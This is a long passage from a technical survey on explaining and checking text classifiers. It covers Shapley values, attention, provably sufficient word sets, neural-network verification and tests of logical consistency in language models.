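Computing the formula directly means evaluating 2,048 sets of words for a document of 11 words and about 10³⁰ for one of 100. A linear score, such as the toy classifier's 2.5, is easy to divide among the words without enumerating these sets. But dividing a probability from a logistic regression, such as 0.924, is intractable in general. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) proves that this task is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle, even if the words are independent. For neural networks, Marzouk and colleagues prove that even baseline SHAP, the simplest variant, is hard to compute.

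Programs therefore usually estimate Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP fits a linear model to altered copies of the text, as LIME does. LIME's weights don't give the Shapley values, so Kernel SHAP uses weights for which the exact fit does. The estimates scale to larger problems but lack formal guarantees.

### Gradients and relevance

Deleting words takes many runs of the network, while computing a gradient takes one backward pass. *What is relevant in a text document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2017) compared a gradient method with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the score itself among the words. Starting at the output, each neuron passes its share of the score back to the neurons below it, roughly in proportion to how much each contributed to its value. Where a neuron takes the maximum of several inputs, the largest input gets the whole share. The total stays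 the same from layer to layer, so the words' shares add up to the score.

In a linear classifier, the gradient method ranks words by the square of their weight, wⱼ², so the ranking doesn't reflect how often a word occurs or whether it counts for or against the class. Relevance propagation gives each word wⱼxⱼ plus an equal share of the bias. In the message about the kettle, each of the 11 words gets −1.0/11, or about −0.09, from the bias. "Refund" scores 1.91, and "kettle" scores −0.09 even though its weight is zero.

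Integrated gradients are a compromise between the two. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, add up gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

attributionᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

For text, the suggested baseline x′ is a set of zero embedding vectors. The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), which is called completeness. This property does not justify using a straight line from x′ to x. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that other paths also give complete attributions and keep the method's other properties, except possibly the symmetric treatment of inputs. With text, most points along any such path are vectors that do not correspond to a word.

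### Attention weights

Many neural classifiers have an attention layer, which averages the words' vectors using weights that the network calculates from the text. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so they look like a ready-made explanation of the decision.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested in two ways whether attention weights explain a prediction. First, they compared the weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word. The weights did not correlate strongly with either measure, although the two measures agreed well with each other. Second, they shuffled the weights, and also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the prediction nearly unchanged. They found such weights, and argued that the original weights therefore could not be the explanation of the prediction.

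Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that Jain and Wallace detached the weights from the parameters that compute them. An attention layer cannot set each weight freely for each document, so perhaps no trained model would produce the alternative weights. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) addresses this by searching for models with different attention. Changing a trained model's attention while keeping its other parameters fixed greatly reduced its accuracy, but training an entirely new model to have different attention did not.

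The objection weakens the second test, since another model's attention provides little evidence of how this model works, but it doesn't justify using attention weights to measure the importance of words. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* also reports that attention correlates more strongly with the importance of the network's intermediate vectors than with the importance of the input words. By the time the layer averages the vectors, each may already contain information from neighboring words. A large weight on the vector for "broken" may therefore be partly due to "great."

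### Averaged deletions and whole sentences

*Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) presents FRED, a newer method that combines these ideas. FRED looks for a small set of influential words and also gives each word a score. It makes about 3,000 copies of the document, in which each word has a one-half chance of being replaced. The drop for a set of words is the classifier's average output over all copies minus its average over the copies where every word in the set was replaced. FRED considers sets of up to ten words and returns the smallest it finds whose drop is at least 15% of the average over all copies.

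FRED can give a different answer from SEDC. With the toy classifier's score, the copies of the message about the kettle average 0.75, and those without "refund" average −0.25. The drop of 1.0 is far above the 15% threshold, so "refund" alone is enough. Yet deleting "refund" from the real message leaves it labeled a complaint. The estimates for large sets of words are also rough, because on average only about three of the 3,000 copies lack any particular set of ten words.

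Lopardo and colleagues proved that FRED behaves sensibly on simple models. On linear models, for instance, it never selects a word with a negative weight. They also compared it with other methods on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. On restaurant reviews, where the methods selected sets of the same size, deleting the selected words lowered the output by an average of 0.548 for FRED, 0.528 for LIME and 0.323 for SHAP. On film reviews, the drop was 0.249 for FRED and 0.219 for LIME, but FRED had selected 6.9% of the words and LIME only 3.8%. A version of FRED that replaces words with ones of opposite sentiment also selected 3.8%, and its drop was 0.209. FRED's larger drop on film reviews may therefore be due to deleting more text. FRED also scored best on a measure that does not depend on set size, which tracks the output as the top-ranked words are deleted one by one.

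Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2026), in *Making Sense of LLM Decisions*, explain language models with sentences instead of words. Their surrogate, ProtoSurE, learns to imitate the model's labels and needs no labels from people. It turns each sentence into a vector and compares it with learned prototypes. It illustrates each prototype with the closest training sentence. In their example, a sentence in a hotel review saying that the room was spotless has a similarity of 0.92 to a cleanliness prototype with a weight of 0.95, so it adds 0.87 to the positive score. Sentences about the staff and the breakfast add 0.70 and 0.45, for a total of 2.02.

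Across four language models and four datasets, ProtoSurE gave the same label as the language model 89.6% of the time. In the other 10.4% of cases, it explains a decision that the language model did not make. Even when the labels match, the two may have reached them for different reasons, just as the three versions of the toy classifier gave every training message the same score with quite different weights for "refund."

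Wei and colleagues therefore also deleted the sentences that each method rated important. For three of the models, deleting the sentences chosen by ProtoSurE lowered the probability by 0.192 on average, compared with 0.138 for integrated gradients, the next best method. For GPT-4o-mini, a closed model from OpenAI, the drop on hotel reviews was only 0.005 with ProtoSurE and 0.004 with the model's own ratings, so neither set of sentences seems to have affected the probability much.

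### Why the methods disagree

Arras and colleagues found that the gradient method and relevance propagation disagree widely even on a linear SVM, where every weight is available to both. On newsgroup posts, the two methods gave the same top word for 50.9% of documents and the same top four for only 1.6%. Both calculations are exact, so the disagreement comes from differences in what the methods measure, not from estimation error.

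"Great, broken again" shows how much the answers can differ. In the table, each word's presence is a number that can vary between 0 and 1, and the extra feature is the product of the two.

| Comparison | "great" | "broken" |
|---|---|---|
| Message with and without the word | +1.0 | +5.2 |
| Gradient at the full message | +1.0 | +5.2 |
| From a blank page, adding "great" first | −3.0 | +5.2 |
| From a blank page, adding "broken" first | +1.0 | +1.2 |
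| Shapley values from a blank page | −1.0 | +3.2 |
| Integrated gradients from a blank page | −1.0 | +3.2 |
| LIME fitted to the score, all copies weighted equally | −1.0 | +3.2 |
| LIME, nearly all weight on the message and single deletions | +1.0 | +5.2 |

Every row is a correct calculation on the same classifier. "Great" counts against a complaint when it stands alone and for one when it stands next to "broken," and a single number for its importance has to combine these effects in some way. "The importance of 'great' is −1.0" therefore has no definite meaning unless it comes with the comparison used to calculate it, as "Without 'great' the message scores 0.2" does.

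Redundant words also make it hard to find one ranking that holds for every equally good model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof, which has been verified by the proof checker Lean, assumes only that some equally good models rank the features differently. For example, one version of the toy classifier relies on "refund," and another, equally accurate version relies on "want." A ranking that puts either word first misdescribes one of these versions. A ranking can avoid this error by leaving the two words unranked or by applying to only one version.

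### What an importance number cannot settle

People often use an attribution to predict what would happen if the input changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such predictions can be no better than guessing. The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

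The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that some of the baseline lies outside the neighborhood of interest. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to join any behavior inside that neighborhood to simple piecewise linear behavior outside it, as neural networks of reasonable size can.

Suppose a user sees only the attribution and wants to know whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases. Any rule for deciding has a true positive rate and a true negative rate, each measured in the worst case over the possible models. By the theorem, these rates add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

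A model with one feature shows why. Suppose its output is 1 at the input x = 1 and 0 at the baseline x = 0. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the difference in outputs, 1 − 0 = 1. The attribution is therefore the same whether the output is still rising at the input or has peaked earlier and is falling. The full proof constructs such a pair of models for any attribution and any two behaviors near the input.

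This is a worst-case result, and models trained on real data might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues tested neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets, but no text datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

The theorem also does not apply directly to a word that is either present or absent, because such a feature cannot vary continuously. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof extends to discrete features with more than a few values, which could include word counts. But a similar failure can occur with only two values. A purely linear classifier with a bias of −1.0 and weights of −1.0 for "great" and +3.2 for "broken" gives "Great, broken again" a score of 1.2, the same as the classifier with the extra feature. The two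 classifiers also have the same Shapley values when the baseline is a blank page. Yet deleting "great" raises the linear classifier's score to 2.2 and lowers the other one's to 0.2, so the Shapley values cannot show whether deleting the word would raise or lower the score.

If the user knows that the model is linear, the standard methods recover its behavior exactly. A gradient correctly describes the effect of a sufficiently small change. A user who can run the model can also test a change directly. Assuming a limit on how steeply the output can change, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that for ten continuous features, about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of cases where a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. Testing the deletion of "great" takes one run, but the shortened message may be unlike anything a customer would write, and the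 result covers only that deletion.

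## Explanations that can be proved

A minimal removal set identifies words whose removal would undo a decision. A provably sufficient set, also called an abductive explanation, is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the predicted class whatever values the other features take in a stated range.

Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, gives the standard definition. Let d be the document's text vector and C the classifier. A set S of features is sufficient if

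for every allowed vector x: if xⱼ = dⱼ for every feature j in S, then C(x) = C(d)

and no smaller set inside S may have the same property. One run of the classifier is enough to check a removal set, but this definition covers every allowed vector, including ones nobody has tried, so proving sufficiency usually requires reasoning about the classifier's formula.

### Two sufficient sets for one complaint

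The message about the kettle contains every word that affects the toy classifier's score except "great." If a customer may add or remove any word in the vocabulary, we can test a set of features by holding them fixed and giving the others the values that lower the score most. For those others, this means dropping "refund," "broken" and "late" and including "thanks" and "great."

| Features held fixed | Lowest possible score | Sufficient? |
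|---|---|---|
| "refund" present | −2.5 | no |
| "refund," "broken" and "late" present | −0.5 | no |
| "great" absent | −1.5 | no |
| "refund" present, "great" absent | 0.5 | yes |
| "broken" present, "great" absent | −0.3 | no |
| "broken" and "late" present, "great" absent | 0.5 | yes |

The two sufficient sets are {refund present, great absent} and {broken present, late present, great absent}. Both include the absence of "great," which SEDC could not find for this message because it only deletes words.

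If customers may only remove words, "great" can never appear, so the sufficient sets shrink to {refund} and {broken, late}. They shrink only because the range of allowed inputs has changed, since the classifier, the message and the label are the same as before.

### How sufficient sets and changes fit together

When any word may be added or removed, there are three minimal sets of words whose change flips the label: {great}, {refund, broken} and {refund, late}. Marques-Silva calls such a set a contrastive explanation. Each sufficient set shares at least one word with every contrastive explanation. The sufficient set {refund, great} shares "great" with the first and "refund" with the other two. The sufficient set {broken, late, great} shares "great" with the first, "broken" with the second and "late" with the third.

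This relationship, called duality, holds for every classifier. If a sufficient set shared no feature with some label-flipping set, the label could be flipped without touching the sufficient set, so that set would not be sufficient. Conversely, if a set shares a feature with every minimal label-flipping set, a change that leaves the set alone cannot include a whole label-flipping set, so it cannot flip the label. The minimal provably sufficient sets are therefore exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every contrastive explanation, and the contrastive explanations are exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every provably sufficient set.

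When words may only be removed, the contrastive explanations are the minimal removal sets, so a complete list of removal sets would determine all the sufficient sets. An incomplete list, such as one from a search that stops after a fixed number of steps, gives only candidate sufficient sets, because a set that shares a word with every removal set on the list may share none with a removal set that the search did not find.

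### Guarantees made of absent words

With a large vocabulary, most of a guarantee may concern words that are not in the document. If the toy classifier's vocabulary gains 25,000 mildly favorable words, each with a weight of −0.01, together they could lower the score by 250. With all the original message's words held in place and "great" kept out, the score is 2.5, so it stays positive only if the message gains at most 249 of the new words. A guarantee that holds whatever other words are added must therefore include the absence of at least 24,751 words.

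Limiting the allowed inputs makes the guarantee short again. If a customer may add at most ten words, {refund present, great absent} is sufficient, because ten of the new words lower its worst score only from 0.5 to 0.4. But this guarantee does not cover a customer who adds 60 friendly words. Readers need to know the range of inputs to interpret a sufficient set, just as they need to know the comparison to interpret an importance number.

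Absent features also matter to image classifiers. In *VERIX*, Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) computed a sufficient set of pixels for a network's correct classification of a handwritten 2. The set included pixels on the pen stroke and blank background pixels, where extra ink might have turned the digit into a 0 or a 3. A person asked to mark the important pixels would probably have marked only the stroke.

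### A fast method for linear classifiers

For a linear classifier, finding a smallest sufficient set takes little more than sorting a list. The method comes from Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*:

1. For each feature, compute how far the score could fall if that feature alone moved to its worst allowed value.
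2. Compute the score with every feature at its worst value.
3. Restore the features to their actual values in order of their possible fall, largest first, until the score clears the threshold.

In the message about the kettle, the possible falls are 3.0 for "great," 2.0 for "refund," 1.2 for "broken," 0.8 for "late" and 0 for "thanks," which is already at its worst. The worst score is −4.5. Restoring "great" raises it to −1.5, and restoring "refund" as well raises it to 0.5. No smaller set works, because "great" has the largest possible fall and restoring it alone leaves the score negative. The running time is log-linear, growing roughly as n log n for n features, which is the time needed to sort them.

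Word counts and tf-idf values also require an upper and a lower limit for each feature. A word with a negative weight lowers the score most at its highest allowed count, so without an upper limit there may be no worst case to compute.

The same method works for naive Bayes, an old and popular text classifier. Naive Bayes multiplies the probability of a class by the probability of each feature's value within that class, treating the features as independent. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the difference between two classes' sums is a linear score.

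Marques-Silva and colleagues tested the method on naive Bayes classifiers for 37 datasets. Computing a single sufficient set took at most a few tens of microseconds. An earlier exact method had to translate each classifier into a decision diagram first, and the translation finished for only nine of the 37 within the limits of two hours and 32 gigabytes of memory.

The program was fast enough to reveal that a single classification can have many sufficient sets. Across 94,174 classified examples, it found an average of about 29,000 per example, even though it stopped counting at a million. As with removal sets, someone must choose which one to show. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) describes one response, formal feature attribution, which scores a feature by the share of sufficient sets that contain it. In the toy case, the absence of "great" scores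 1, while "refund," "broken" and "late" each score 0.5. Given that absence, "refund" is enough by itself but "broken" is enough only together with "late," and the scores don't show this difference.

### Other classifiers and the cost of proof

Sufficient sets can also be computed quickly for decision trees. This computation is needed even though trees look readable, because the path an input follows can include redundant tests. In an example from Marques-Silva, a tree classifies a tic-tac-toe board using a path with five tests, but two of the answers already guarantee the label. The redundant part of a path can be arbitrarily long.

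For classifiers in general, merely checking that a given set is sufficient is co-NP-complete, which makes it as hard as proving that a logic puzzle has no solution. No known method does this quickly in every case. *FAME* (2026) lists random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and neural networks among the hard cases. Marques-Silva points out that this is the worst case, and that modern solvers routinely decide logic formulas with millions of variables.

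Given a solver that can check one set, finding a minimal one takes only one check per feature. Wu and colleagues use this procedure for neural networks:

1. Start with every feature fixed, which is always sufficient.
2. Free one feature and ask the solver whether any allowed input now changes the prediction.
3. If there is no such input, leave the feature free. Otherwise fix it again, and keep the solver's counterexample as an illustration of why the feature matters.
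4. Repeat until every feature has had its turn.

The order affects the result. In the toy case, starting with "refund" frees that feature and produces the longer of the two sufficient sets. Wu and colleagues therefore start with the features to which the network's output is least sensitive. The resulting set is minimal, meaning that no feature can be dropped from it, but a different sufficient set may be smaller.

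### When features depend on each other

Many combinations of features never occur, and excluding them makes some guarantees shorter but can also produce misleading ones. Suppose every allowed message containing "want" also contains "refund," though not the reverse. For the message about the kettle, {want present, great absent} is now sufficient, but only because "want" is a sign of "refund"; "want" itself has a weight of zero.

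Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, show that there can be very many such superfluous explanations. In their example, a classifier reads a single feature, which is 1 exactly when about half or more of the other features are 1. With 20 other features and a cutoff of ten, every choice of ten is a minimal sufficient set, which gives 184,756 explanations that omit the one feature the classifier reads.

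Their remedy is to discard an explanation if another covers all the same allowed inputs and more. This removes the explanation with "want," because the one with "refund" also covers messages without "want." But if the two words always occur together, both explanations cover the same messages. Cooper and Amgoud's strictest definition then keeps only one, which may not be the one with the word that the classifier uses.

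Checking whether an explanation passes this comparison is also computationally hard. The problem is complete for Π₂ᵖ, a class that computer scientists believe contains even harder problems than co-NP. Cooper and Amgoud therefore consider a version that takes less computation because it checks explanations only against a sample of inputs. With m examples and n features, finding an ordinary sufficient set for the sample takes time at most proportional to mn², and also comparing coverage raises this bound to m²n².

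Explanations checked only against a sample take less computation to find, but they do not guarantee coherence, the property that explanations for different classes never apply to the same allowed input. Suppose a classifier labels a mouse a mammal because it feeds its young milk, and an eagle a non-mammal because it lays eggs. Both explanations may fit every animal in the sample, but a platypus lays eggs and feeds its young milk, so both apply to it. Explanations that hold for all allowed inputs cannot conflict in this way, since the classifier gives each input only one label.

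### Optimal robust explanations for neural text classifiers

A neural text classifier takes embedding vectors as input. If the words outside an explanation can take any vector, the only set of words that guarantees the label tends to be the whole text, so the guarantee is usually useless. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues, 2021) therefore limits how far each vector may move. In most of its experiments, a word's vector could move anywhere in the smallest box containing the vectors of its k nearest words in the embedding, with k often 15 or 25. An optimal robust explanation is the smallest set of words that guarantees the label however the other words' vectors move within their boxes. Users can also give each word a penalty and ask for the set with the lowest total penalty.

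One of the two algorithms relies on duality. It finds a smallest set of words that contains at least one word from every label-flipping set found so far. A verifier then either proves that the label cannot change while those words are held fixed or returns a counterexample. The words changed in the counterexample form another label-flipping set, and the search repeats until a proof succeeds. The other algorithm searches for the largest set of words that can vary without changing the label.

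La Malfa and colleagues applied these methods to 40 texts from each of three collections: film reviews from SST and IMDB, and Twitter messages. The networks had up to six layers and 20,000 parameters, used five numbers per word and read at most 100 words. In a comparison where each vector could move by a fixed distance instead of within a box, larger distances greatly increased the cost:

| Allowed distance | Words in the explanation | Largest-free-set search | Duality-based search |
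|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.0 | 8 s | 64 s |
| 0.05 | 5.5 | 176 s | 340 s |
| 0.1 | 7.5 | 2,540 s | 3,563 s |

Search times varied widely between texts. Some duality-based searches failed to finish in two hours until La Malfa and colleagues added a fast search for counterexamples that change only a few words, after which one finished in 79 seconds. The fixed distance could also make the result trivial. At a distance of 0.1, the smallest sufficient set for a ten-word review praising a *Lord of the Rings* film was the entire review.

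The method can also test whether a decision depends on protected words, such as names, that should not matter. The test holds all the other words fixed and lets only the protected words vary. If the verifier finds a change of label, every sufficient set must include at least one protected word. In one example, every explanation had to include the name "Derrida."

La Malfa and colleagues compared their guarantees with Anchors, a method that looks for a set of words that nearly always preserves the label in a random sample of altered texts. For simple networks on SST, the anchors preserved the label in 99.6% of samples, but the verifier could certify only 12.5% of the anchors. For convolutional networks, which look for patterns in short runs of words, the figures were 99.5% and zero. A high success rate in a sample therefore does not prove that an anchor always preserves the label. But the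 boxes contain vectors that belong to no word, so a counterexample need not correspond to any sentence. Because of this mismatch, called the embedding gap, the low percentages do not measure how often a real change of wording would change the label despite the anchor.

A successful proof covers every replacement of a free word by one of its k nearest neighbors, since their vectors all lie in the box. It does not cover added, deleted or reordered words. A guarantee that adding "great" to a complaint won't change its classification would need a different range of inputs.

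### Proving it on a smaller network first

Verification slows down as networks grow. Proving a guarantee for a simpler model is faster, but a guarantee proved for an ordinary surrogate may not hold for the original model. Martens and Provost's decision tree sometimes disagreed with the SVM it imitated, so a set that is sufficient for the tree may not be sufficient for the SVM. *FAME* makes the same general point about guarantees computed on surrogates.

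In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) build a smaller network whose proofs carry over to the original. They merge neurons that behave similarly and track the largest error the merging could cause. The smaller network outputs a range for each class score, and the original network's score always lies within it. If the range for the predicted class stays above all the others, the label is fixed in the original network too.

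A small example in their paper has three inputs and two classes. With the second and third inputs fixed, the merged network gives ranges of 12 to 28 for class 1 and 31 to 59 for class 2. The ranges do not overlap, so these two inputs are sufficient for class 2. With only the third input fixed, the ranges are 4 to 28 and 17 to 59, which overlap, so it is still unclear whether that input alone is sufficient. Splitting one neuron off again narrows the ranges to 8 to 22 and 37 to 55. These no longer overlap, so the third input alone is sufficient. This cycle of merging neurons and splitting them again where necessary is called abstraction and refinement. In the worst case it returns to the full network, so it loses no explanations.

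The main tests used images. For a network with about 400,000 weights that classifies handwritten digits, the new method cut the average time per explanation from 208 to 122 seconds. For a network with about 4 million weights that recognizes objects, it cut the average from 1,838 to 1,181 seconds. With a 100-second limit on the digits, the new method reduced the explanation to an average of 204 of the 784 pixels, compared with 409 for the standard method.

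The only text test used a small network that classifies medical questions by safety. Abstraction hardly helped, cutting the time from 0.71 seconds to 0.66, because the network had few nonlinear parts to merge. The explanations averaged 6.67 features, which were coordinates of a sentence embedding rather than words. The guarantee is mathematically exact, but a customer or manager could not understand the explanation.

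Later work has made the computation faster. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) reports results for networks with hundreds of thousands of neurons, trained to make proofs of robustness easier. It also notes that the techniques may need substantial changes because language is discrete. *FAME* removes the need to process features in a particular order. The text networks in these experiments are still far smaller than BERT, let alone current language models.

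### From proofs about labels to proofs about circuits

Whether a set is provably sufficient depends only on which label the classifier gives each allowed input. A program that looked up the toy classifier's outputs in a table would have exactly the same sufficient sets. The proof is therefore faithful to the classifier's behavior over the stated range, but it does not describe how the classifier produces that behavior.

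A proof about the process has to refer to parts of the network. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, attempts this for circuits, which are small groups of components and connections that carry out one task. The main task is to choose between a single and a double closing quotation mark, a classification with two labels. For a given list of inputs, a solver checks four properties:

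- The circuit gives the same answer as a short reference program.
- Changes to irrelevant parts of the text do not alter the answer.
- Every connection matters, in that removing it changes the answer for at least one input.
- The answer survives any small change, up to a stated size, in the circuit's final internal vector.

Somani first proved all four for circuits in a model with about 8,000 parameters, using 128 inputs per task. The proofs were much harder for a model the size of GPT-2, an early language model with more than 100 million parameters. One circuit with 17 connections answered 511 of 512 new prompts correctly, which does not prove it correct. For a similar task with brackets, the only exact circuit retained all 144 of the model's attention heads, the units that move information between words.

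Somani therefore changed the model to make a proof possible. The changes included removing a step that rescales the internal vectors, replacing two attention heads with short symbolic programs, and retraining only the parameters attached to those programs. The resulting quotation-mark circuit has three connections, and the solver verified all four properties on 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds. Running the circuit on each prompt would have been enough to check its answers, but the last property needed the solver because it covers infinitely many small changes to the internal vector.

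The proof covers only this rebuilt circuit on those prompts, and Somani reports a counterexample outside the list. It also does not show that the full model relies on the circuit. When Somani disabled both symbolic programs, the rest of the model still chose the right quotation mark for 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, using a route that existed before the programs were installed.

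## What logical consistency requires and how it is imposed

A deterministic classifier always gives the same text vector the same label, so it cannot contradict itself about a single vector. Two decisions conflict only under a rule that connects them. For example, the toy classifier correctly calculates different labels for "I want a refund" and "I want my money back", and these labels contradict each other only if messages with the same meaning are required to get the same label. A classifier can follow one such rule and break another, so it is consistent only with respect to a particular rule.

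### The main rules

In the table, C(x) is the label of text x, s(x) is its score for a class, A(x) means x gets label A, and x ≻ y means the classifier ranks x above y.

| Rule | Formal statement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase invariance | If x and x′ mean the same, C(x) = C(x′) | "I want a refund" and "I want my money back" get the same label |
| Negation | Exactly one of p and not-p is true | "The kettle works" and "The kettle does not work" cannot both be true |
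| Monotonicity | If x′ is x with more evidence for the class, s(x′) ≥ s(x) | Adding "It also came late" never lowers the complaint score |
| Exclusive labels | Never both A(x) and B(x) | No review is both positive and negative overall |
| Nested labels | If A(x), then B(x) | Every refund request is also a request |
| Transitivity | If x ≻ y and y ≻ z, then x ≻ z | If complaint 1 is more urgent than 2, and 2 than 3, then 1 is more urgent than 3 |

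The rules about labels are the easiest to check, because a program can compare the labels of every document. For the rules about paraphrases and negation, someone must first decide whether one text paraphrases or negates the other.

Negation is especially hard to handle. The toy classifier ignores "not," so it gives "The kettle is broken" and "The kettle is not broken" the same score of 0.2 and labels both as complaints. But a rule that "not" always reverses the label would also be wrong, since "This aircraft is not private" is as neutral as the sentence without "not." The strict rule works best for yes-or-no questions. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) describes how the language model Llama 2 70B broke this rule by answering "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one.

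### Testing without correct answers

Ordinary tests need documents that people have labeled. A consistency test needs only a rule and a way to produce related texts. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced a widely used method called CheckList, which has three types of test:

- **Minimum functionality tests** are simple examples with known labels, such as "The food is not poor," which should not count as negative.
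- **Invariance tests** change something that should not matter, such as the name of a city in a tweet about an airline, and require the same label.
- **Directional tests** change something that should matter in a known direction. Adding "You are lame" to the tweet must not make its sentiment more positive.

In late 2019, changing place names changed the output of commercial sentiment programs from Microsoft, Google and Amazon in 7.0%, 20.8% and 14.8% of tests, respectively. Adding a negative phrase made the sentiment noticeably more positive in 0.8%, 34.6% and 5.0% of tests. These programs are now old, but the tests are still in use.

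Software engineers call the second and third types metamorphic tests. Each checks a rule that if inputs are related in one way, their outputs must be related in another. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 such rules from earlier work and applied 36 of them to GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2. In about 560,000 tests, the models broke the rules 18% of the time. Chance explains only part of this, because when the failed tests were rerun for a total of ten runs each, 62% failed at least six times.

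However, many of the failures came from flaws in the tests. Cho and colleagues examined 967 of them by hand and judged 62% to be real errors by the model. The most common flaw was that a program had changed the text too much or too little. One misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul," which a person might not recognize either. Replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review may rightly raise its sentiment score.

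A real failure in a language model also doesn't show what to repair. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) notes that a failed test of ordinary software points to a place in the code, whereas the cause of a language model's failure may lie somewhere in billions of parameters.

### How often current models break the rules

Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, were more careful than most to preserve meaning when rewording questions. They took 200 multiple-choice questions from two medical collections, MedQA and DiagnosisQA, and had GPT-4o-mini reword each in ten ways, for example by expanding abbreviations or replacing clinical terms with everyday ones. They kept a rewording only if at least two of three inference models classified the original and the rewording as implying each other. Two language models and a clinician then reviewed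 those that passed, which left 1,761 of the 2,000 rewordings.

The study tested 16 open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each model always picked the most probable of five answers, so every change of answer came from the wording. Between 7% and 17% of the rewordings changed the answer, depending on the model and the collection. For 15% to 37% of the questions, the model was right on one version and wrong on another. The second range is higher because one bad rewording out of about nine is enough for a question to count.

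Reframing the question caused the most instability, while expanding abbreviations and switching to the passive voice caused little. Models with medical training were not consistently more stable than general ones. Some of the instability came from compressing the models' weights to 4 bits to save memory. Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer on 7% of the DiagnosisQA rewordings with compressed weights, but on 3% at full precision.

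Stronger models do better on simple rewording but can still fail on logical rewording. For *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 questions with the possible answers "yes," "no" and "cannot be determined," and four logical variants of each. One variant might replace "if it is raining, the ground is wet" with its contrapositive, "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining." The figures below are percentages.

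| Model | Original question right | All five versions right | Right on original and contrapositive | Right on original and passive voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 | 72.4 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning effort | 96.0 | 85.4 | 94.5 | 98.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 | 93.8 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 92.9 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 99.0 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 99.7 |

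The second column of figures mixes consistency with correctness, because a model that gives the same wrong answer five times also fails. Even so, if the variants were as easy as the originals and errors were independent, GPT-5.4-mini would get all five right about 95% of the time. More reasoning helped GPT-5.4-mini a great deal. GPT-5.4 improved on nested negations, but it also began answering "cannot be determined" to questions about "all" and "some" that did have an answer, which canceled the gains.

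Negation causes even more trouble when models answer open-ended questions. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then inserted "not." Eight models repeated their original answer on 37% to 71% of the questions they had first answered correctly. GPT-5.6 Luna did so on 52% and Claude Sonnet 5 on about 40%. In the open models, repetition was more common when the model was more confident in the original answer. Yoon and colleagues traced this to how the models they examined process "not." These models suppress the original answer and promote a favored alternative from the same category, but the suppression can be too weak to overcome a confident answer. These rates come from question answering, so they do not carry over directly to classifiers with a fixed list of labels.

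Transitivity matters when a language model judges texts by comparing them two at a time. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), judges compared long answers to questions, and the rate of cycles (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Some studies also count ties. Under the definition in *TrustJudge* (2025), a judge violates transitivity if A ties with B and B with C, but A does not tie with C. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites a finding that ties account for 85% to 90% of violations. Such violations can be reasonable, since two differences that are each too small to notice may add up to a noticeable one, but this does not explain a true cycle.

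The violation rate also depends on whether it is counted per document or per set of three summaries. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) reports that when Llama 3.1 70B judged the fluency of summaries, two-thirds of the documents had at least one violation. But each document had eight summaries, which form 56 sets of three, so a low rate per set can produce that result.

### Penalties during training

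The most flexible way to impose a rule is to penalize violations during training. The difficulty is that a rule is either true or false, while training needs a quantity that changes smoothly. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, replace each true-or-false statement with the probability that the model gives it. If a and b are the probabilities of A and B, then "if A, then B" becomes min(1, b/a). The penalty is the negative logarithm of this:

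penalty = max(0, log a − log b)

The penalty is zero when B is at least as probable as A. The same method turns a labeled example into the usual training error, so a program can add the penalty to that error.

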